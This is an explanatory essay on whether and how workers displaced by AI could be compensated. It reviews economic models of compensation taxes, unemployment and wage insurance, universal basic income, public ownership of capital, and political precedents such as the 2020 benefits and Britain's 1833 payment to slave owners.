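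In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that a new technology can always benefit everyone if markets work well and redistribution costs nothing. If redistribution is costly, the technology can benefit everyone only when that cost is low enough. Otherwise, workers have good reason to oppose it.

When markets work badly, even free redistribution may not be enough. Their example is farming around the start of the twentieth century, when better methods lowered crop prices. Farmers became too poor to move to the cities or buy manufactured goods, and city workers suffered too. They do not think this necessarily describes AI.

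They also answer the "hard-boiled" view that Hicks described in 1939, that losers should have allowed for the risk. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners would now be paying the losers under contract. Nobody sold such insurance, and a worker who tried to buy it today would face a very high premium. Government compensation would provide the protection that the insurance market could not.

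Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly hopeful about the cost of compensation. They suggest taxing things whose supply cannot shrink in response, and show that a tax on capital can also pay for compensation if owners don't cut back much when taxed. This makes the 84 percent case somewhat less worrying. Workers' losses are so large there because capital grows slowly, but capital that responds little to higher returns should also respond little to a tax, so taxing the owners' windfall would have a relatively low economic cost.

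Income taxes are harder to use. Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2022), in *Generalized Compensation Principle*, examined whether a government could compensate everyone by adjusting only the income tax. Kaldor and Hicks had in effect assumed that it could send each person a separate bill or check for exactly their gain or loss. An income tax is cruder, and it sets off a chain of further effects:

1. A new technology lowers some wages, and the government cuts taxes for the people affected.
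2. The lower tax rates change how much they work.
3. That changes the wage for their kind of work and for other kinds, creating new gains and losses.
4. The government has to adjust taxes again to offset these, and so on until the changes die out.

The three economists derived a formula for the tax schedule at the end of this chain and for its effect on the budget. The government can compensate everyone if the budget does not go into deficit. They applied the formula to industrial robots in the United States. They used earlier estimates of how one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase from 1990 to 2007, affected wages at each level of pay.

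Low-paid workers lost most from robots. Someone at the tenth percentile, earning $9,500 a year, would need a tax cut of $70 to be compensated. Someone at the 85th percentile, earning about $75,000, had gained slightly from robots but would still receive a tax cut of $58, because the lower tax rates would lead people at that level to work more, which would push down their wages. The income tax could not pay for full compensation, since the robots and the compensation together would leave the government with a deficit of $145 per worker, compared with $47 from the robots alone.

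This calculation leaves out whatever the owners of robots gained, since firms in the model make no profits and the government taxes only earnings. It therefore does not show that the gains from robots were too small. It does suggest that a government will struggle to compensate workers by moving money among them if it does not tax those gains.

The method also works less well for large shocks. Schulz and colleagues found that it offset at least 95 percent of the losses when wages fell by 1 percent, but as little as 53 percent when they fell by 10 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work fall by more than 10 percent, before counting unemployment. An ordinary income tax also treats people with the same income alike, so it cannot favor an accountant whose pay has fallen to $70,000 over an electrician whose pay has risen to that level.

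### A tax that rises and then falls

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask how the tax needed to compensate displaced workers changes as AI improves. In their model, people build AI, and some of the workers it replaces compete with it directly. Those workers' wages have to match the price of AI, so they fall as AI gets cheaper, while the wages of the people who build AI rise.

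The smallest tax that leaves every worker at least as well off is the one that returns replaceable workers to their old pay. Suppose the two groups are equal in number, both start on 100, contribute equally to the production of other goods, and only the second group builds AI. The model then gives these results:

| AI productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Smallest tax on AI builders |
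|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% |

The tax rate first rises because replaceable workers lose pay quickly while the builders are not yet very rich. It later falls because workers have little pay left to lose and the builders' income keeps growing. The more generous aim of equal pay for both groups would need a tax rate that never stops rising. That rate would be 37.5 percent when AI productivity is 4 and 47 percent when it is 16.

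These rates are probably too low, because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount however heavily they are taxed. A 25 percent tax on top of existing ones would discourage some work and reduce the income available to redistribute. This loss would be greatest in the middle of the transition, when the rate peaks.

Compensating workers would be even harder in the early years if one company controlled AI. Its profits would at first be too small to cover the workers' losses, even if the government took all the profit. In one simulation, a profit tax could cover all the losses only after AI had become almost six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government would also have to tax workers whose wages AI had raised.

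## Proposals to pay displaced workers, and who could bring them about

Most proposals for paying workers displaced by AI take one of three forms. Insurance pays people who lose their jobs or have to take worse-paid ones. Universal basic income (UBI) gives every member of a society a regular, unconditional cash payment. Universal basic capital gives everyone part ownership of productive assets, so that all receive capital income.

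| Payment | Who receives it | How closely it follows the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | People who lose work | Fairly closely, up to a cap and a time limit | Mostly employers, through payroll taxes, and other taxpayers |
| UBI | Everyone | Hardly at all | Whoever pays the tax behind it |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone, perhaps exposed workers first | Hardly at all | Whoever gives up the shares or pays for them |

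### Insurance for lost pay

Insurance comes closest to what Kaldor and Hicks meant by compensation, because it can be based on what each worker used to earn. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out the details and costs of one such scheme. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and permanent, a second tier would guarantee people an income instead. The first tier shares a problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), because somebody must decide what caused each layoff.

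The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced in October 2026, would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. It would set federal minimum standards for benefits, which now vary greatly between states. Blake reports that the bill would let workers claim for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, instead of the usual maximum of 26.

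Many workers could lose pay without unemployment rising that far. Anthropic surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August and ran their expectations through its economic model. The typical answers produced an economy close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment around 5 percent. Cognitive workers as a group would then be short by nearly $600 billion a year, but unemployment would be too low to start the 52-week benefit.

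Even long-running unemployment benefits cover only part of a lasting loss of earnings. Suppose an accountant earning $100,000 is out of work for a year and then finds a job at $85,000. Over ten years, including the year out of work, she loses $235,000. If unemployment insurance paid half her previous wage for the whole first year, which is generous, she would receive $50,000, or about 21 percent of the loss. The earlier wage insurance scheme would add nothing, since it excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000.

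In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends wage insurance and capital accounts, among other measures. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and, once those benefits ran out, provide payments for basic needs. These payments could also go to new graduates who had searched for work without success, whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover because they have not lost a job.

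If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the company would raise the caps on wage insurance but let long-term benefits converge toward a common floor. It argues that when displacement lasts for years, paying people in proportion to their old salaries is hard to defend as fair or affordable. That may be right, but the proposal would abandon full compensation, because an accountant receiving the common floor would be worse off than before, even if it kept her out of poverty.

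Payroll taxes are also an odd way to make the gainers pay. A hospital with many employees contributes much more than an AI company with few, and employers may pass much of the cost on to workers through lower wages.

### An equal payment for unequal losses

A UBI pays everyone the same amount, so no one has to determine who lost what. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, restoring cognitive workers' pay would cost $3.9 trillion a year. Dividing that money equally among the roughly 270 million US adults would give each about $14,400 a year.

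The table below applies the scenario's average wage changes to invented salaries and ignores the taxes that would pay for the scheme.

| Person | Pay without AI | Pay with AI | Equal payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant who loses her job | $100,000 | $0 | $14,400 | −$85,600 |
| Accountant who keeps his job | $100,000 | $88,500 | $14,400 | +$2,900 |
| Electrician | $60,000 | $80,400 | $14,400 | +$34,800 |
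| Retired person | $0 | $0 | $14,400 | +$14,400 |

The total equals the cost of full compensation, but the person with the largest loss recovers a seventh of that loss. To compensate her fully with equal payments, the government would have to give every adult $100,000, at a cost of $27 trillion, or about 61 percent of GDP.

Sperling (2026), a former White House economic adviser, objects in *On AI* that Silicon Valley's version of UBI ignores need and job status, and that its backers offered it as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness rather than prevent it. Sperling wants full employment to be the goal and sees newer "AI dividend" plans as the same idea again. The effect of cash on work is a smaller concern, since low-income adults who received $1,000 a month in a three-year trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received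 $50.

UBI has advantages as a safety net. Nobody has to prove that AI took their job, and the money also reaches people whom employers never hired. But it is poorly targeted as compensation, because if AI displaced only some workers, most of the money would go to people who had lost little or nothing.

### Buying shares before the price rises

Universal basic capital would give people part of AI's profits directly. In the extreme scenario, owners' income after replacing worn-out capital equals about 46 percent of what GDP would be without AI. The cognitive workers' loss equals 11.6 percent of that same GDP. So to pay everyone the same $14,400 from profits, the public would have to own roughly a quarter of the country's capital and spend all the income from it.

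The timing matters because share prices reflect expected profits. If a share costs $100 before investors foresee AI's gains and $300 afterwards, a public fund that buys early makes $200 per share, while one that buys late gets only the ordinary return on $300. The government could still take shares from their owners or tax them to buy some, but by then it would be taking wealth that people already counted as theirs. Some of the rise has already happened. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as preparing stock offerings that would put them among the few companies valued at around $1 trillion.

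Savings also need time to grow. At a return of 7 percent after inflation, $10,000 becomes about $13,100 in four years and $38,700 in twenty. An account opened in 2026 would therefore do little for someone who lost a $100,000 salary in 2030.

Anthropic's framework would extend the capital accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns, first to young people entering work and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could use the money to retrain or relocate. The company concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to compensate for permanent job losses that come soon, and says they must be combined with income support.

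The framework also suggests putting shares in AI companies into these accounts, and it lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible funding if disruption becomes severe. Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it does not say how much it would pay or how much of its own stock it would contribute. It is also not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the most severe case. This makes the offer hard to rely on, particularly since Anthropic would be one of the main gainers.

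### What to tax when wages shrink

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask where governments would find revenue if AI could eventually do nearly all valuable work. In their view, today's main taxes would lose their base one after another.

Revenue from taxes on labor would shrink first. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent, 13.6 percent when it is 45.2 percent, and 3 percent when it is 10 percent. Raising the rate cannot solve this, because even a 100 percent tax that discouraged nobody from working could raise no more than the labor share.

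They would then rely mainly on taxing consumption, which reaches spending from both wages and wealth. Suppose the tax takes a fifth of all spending. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now, or invest at 10 percent for a year and buy $88 worth. The reward for waiting is still 10 percent, so the tax does not discourage saving, but it takes a fifth of the owner's wealth when it is spent. It collects nothing until then, which is a drawback if owners are reinvesting most of their profits while workers are losing their jobs.

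In this stage they would tax AI services only when people buy them for their own use, because a tax on the computing power that businesses use would discourage investment and make the economy smaller. They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and companies with little competition can all earn rents. Taxing rents does no economic damage in theory, but in practice a high profit may be either a rent or the reward for a risk that paid off.

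Even consumption taxes could eventually fail. Korinek and Lockwood imagine autonomous AI systems that produce most goods and use a growing share of them to build more machines, so that little output passes through human households. They would then tax the machines themselves. They compare setting the rate to deciding how much of a growing stock to harvest, since taking more now leaves less for later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually around 4 percent. If AI capital of 100 grew by 10 in a year, people would take about 4 and leave about 106.

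The reasoning about the first stage is useful well before labor becomes irrelevant, because a large fall in labor's share of income weakens payroll taxes. The reasoning about the second stage is far more speculative. The two analyses show how a government could raise the money but give it no reason to do so.

### Why the winners might not pay

The steelworkers' union secured Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in return for accepting lower tariffs. Workers have won other transfers partly because employers needed their labor and governments needed their taxes and votes.

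AI could make companies and governments less dependent on workers. A strike may halt a company that cannot replace its accountants, but if software can do each accountant's work for $20,000 a year, the company has no reason to pay an accountant more than that to return. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to worry about its workers' prosperity.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. As AI replaces that participation, people could gradually lose influence, even if no AI system ever seized power. Losing influence in one area could also speed up its loss in another, for example when those who own the economy use their money to shape politics.

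If Jackson and Kanik's model is right, compensating replaceable workers becomes more affordable over time but also less likely. The tax needed to compensate them eventually falls, but by then they earn so little compared with the people who build AI that they have little bargaining power left.

Many workers exposed to AI already have little collective power. Brookings reports that just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to unions, and that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. People who lost their jobs would then deal with a union when they claimed benefits, and the program would help build an organization that could defend the program.

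Workers will still be able to vote, however, and retired people show how much voters can obtain without supplying labor. Social Security and Medicare together cost roughly what compensation would in the extreme scenario. The comparison is imperfect, because retirees paid into these programs for decades and most younger voters expect to use them one day. Displaced workers would have a similar advantage only if many other voters feared losing their own jobs. Brookings finds that about three quarters of surveyed adults fear that AI will cause job losses, and attributes a flurry of proposals in 2026 to public anxiety and election-year competition. These proposals show that politicians are responding, but financing the benefits would be much harder than proposing them.

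Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that countries already know how to support people who don't work, and that productive technologies make this "easier to implement, not harder". This is a good answer to the objection that the money would not exist, but TAA stayed small for reasons other than a shortage of money. Bruenig's editor adds that whether the country will use these solutions is a separate question.

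### The precedents of 2020 and 1833

Tabarrok replies that governments have paid on a large scale before. He cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a contraction, and Britain's payment to slave owners when it abolished slavery, a single settlement worth roughly 5 percent of GDP.

The American example is the better one because Congress approved aid within weeks in 2020 for workers who mostly had no union and no way to strike. This counts against the claim that only organized workers get paid. But compensation in the extreme scenario would cost about three and a half times as much as the 2020 aid, as a share of GDP, and would continue for as long as the loss did. The government borrowed the money in 2020, as is normal in a slump, whereas those who gain from a permanent change would have to keep paying taxes to fund the compensation.

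Paying quickly was also difficult. Anthropic notes that many state systems were overwhelmed by claims, took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Congress at first added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because old state computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's wage. As a result, some people received more than they had earned and others much less. To compensate individual losses, a government would need better systems in place before the losses occur.

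The British case supports the argument from power more than it rebuts it. Under the Abolition Act of 1833, Parliament granted £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working without pay for several years as "apprentices". Slave owners had allies in Parliament, and some were members themselves, while enslaved people had no vote. The payment shows that a government can raise a great deal of money for losers, but Parliament chose which losers to pay by their influence and treated the loss of human property as the harm to repair. The payment was also smaller than it first appears when compared with the extreme scenario, in which the transfer costs 9 percent of GDP every year. At that rate, 5 percent of GDP would cover less than seven months.

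Tabarrok's point about capacity therefore holds better for a short emergency than for permanent compensation. If workers' influence declines, they would do better to secure a payment while employers still need them. Shares people already own may be harder to take away than a benefit Congress must renew, such as TAA, whose authorization lapsed in 2022. However, a government can tax or seize shares too.

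### Losers in other countries

Voting and bargaining help displaced workers only within a country. Suppose a US company replaces a call center in Manila with AI, bringing its owners and customers 100 and costing the Filipino workers 40. The change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if people in both countries count. The US government can tax the 100 but is not accountable to the workers, and their own government in the Philippines has little power to tax it. Even a Philippine tax on AI services would not apply, because the buyer is in the United States.

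Many of the losers would also get little support from their own countries. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection, and urges countries to build systems for payments and tax collection in advance. It intends the principles of its framework to apply everywhere, but its proposals are for the United States, including capital accounts for Americans.

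Governments outside the United States could buy a stake in the gains without American consent, at least once AI companies sell shares on the stock market. Korinek and Lockwood list sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a country's people, among the measures to take before labor loses its importance. A country with large savings could buy shares fairly easily. The Philippines would have to borrow or cut other spending to buy them, at prices that already include much of the expected gain. If AI then disappointed investors, Filipino taxpayers would bear the loss.
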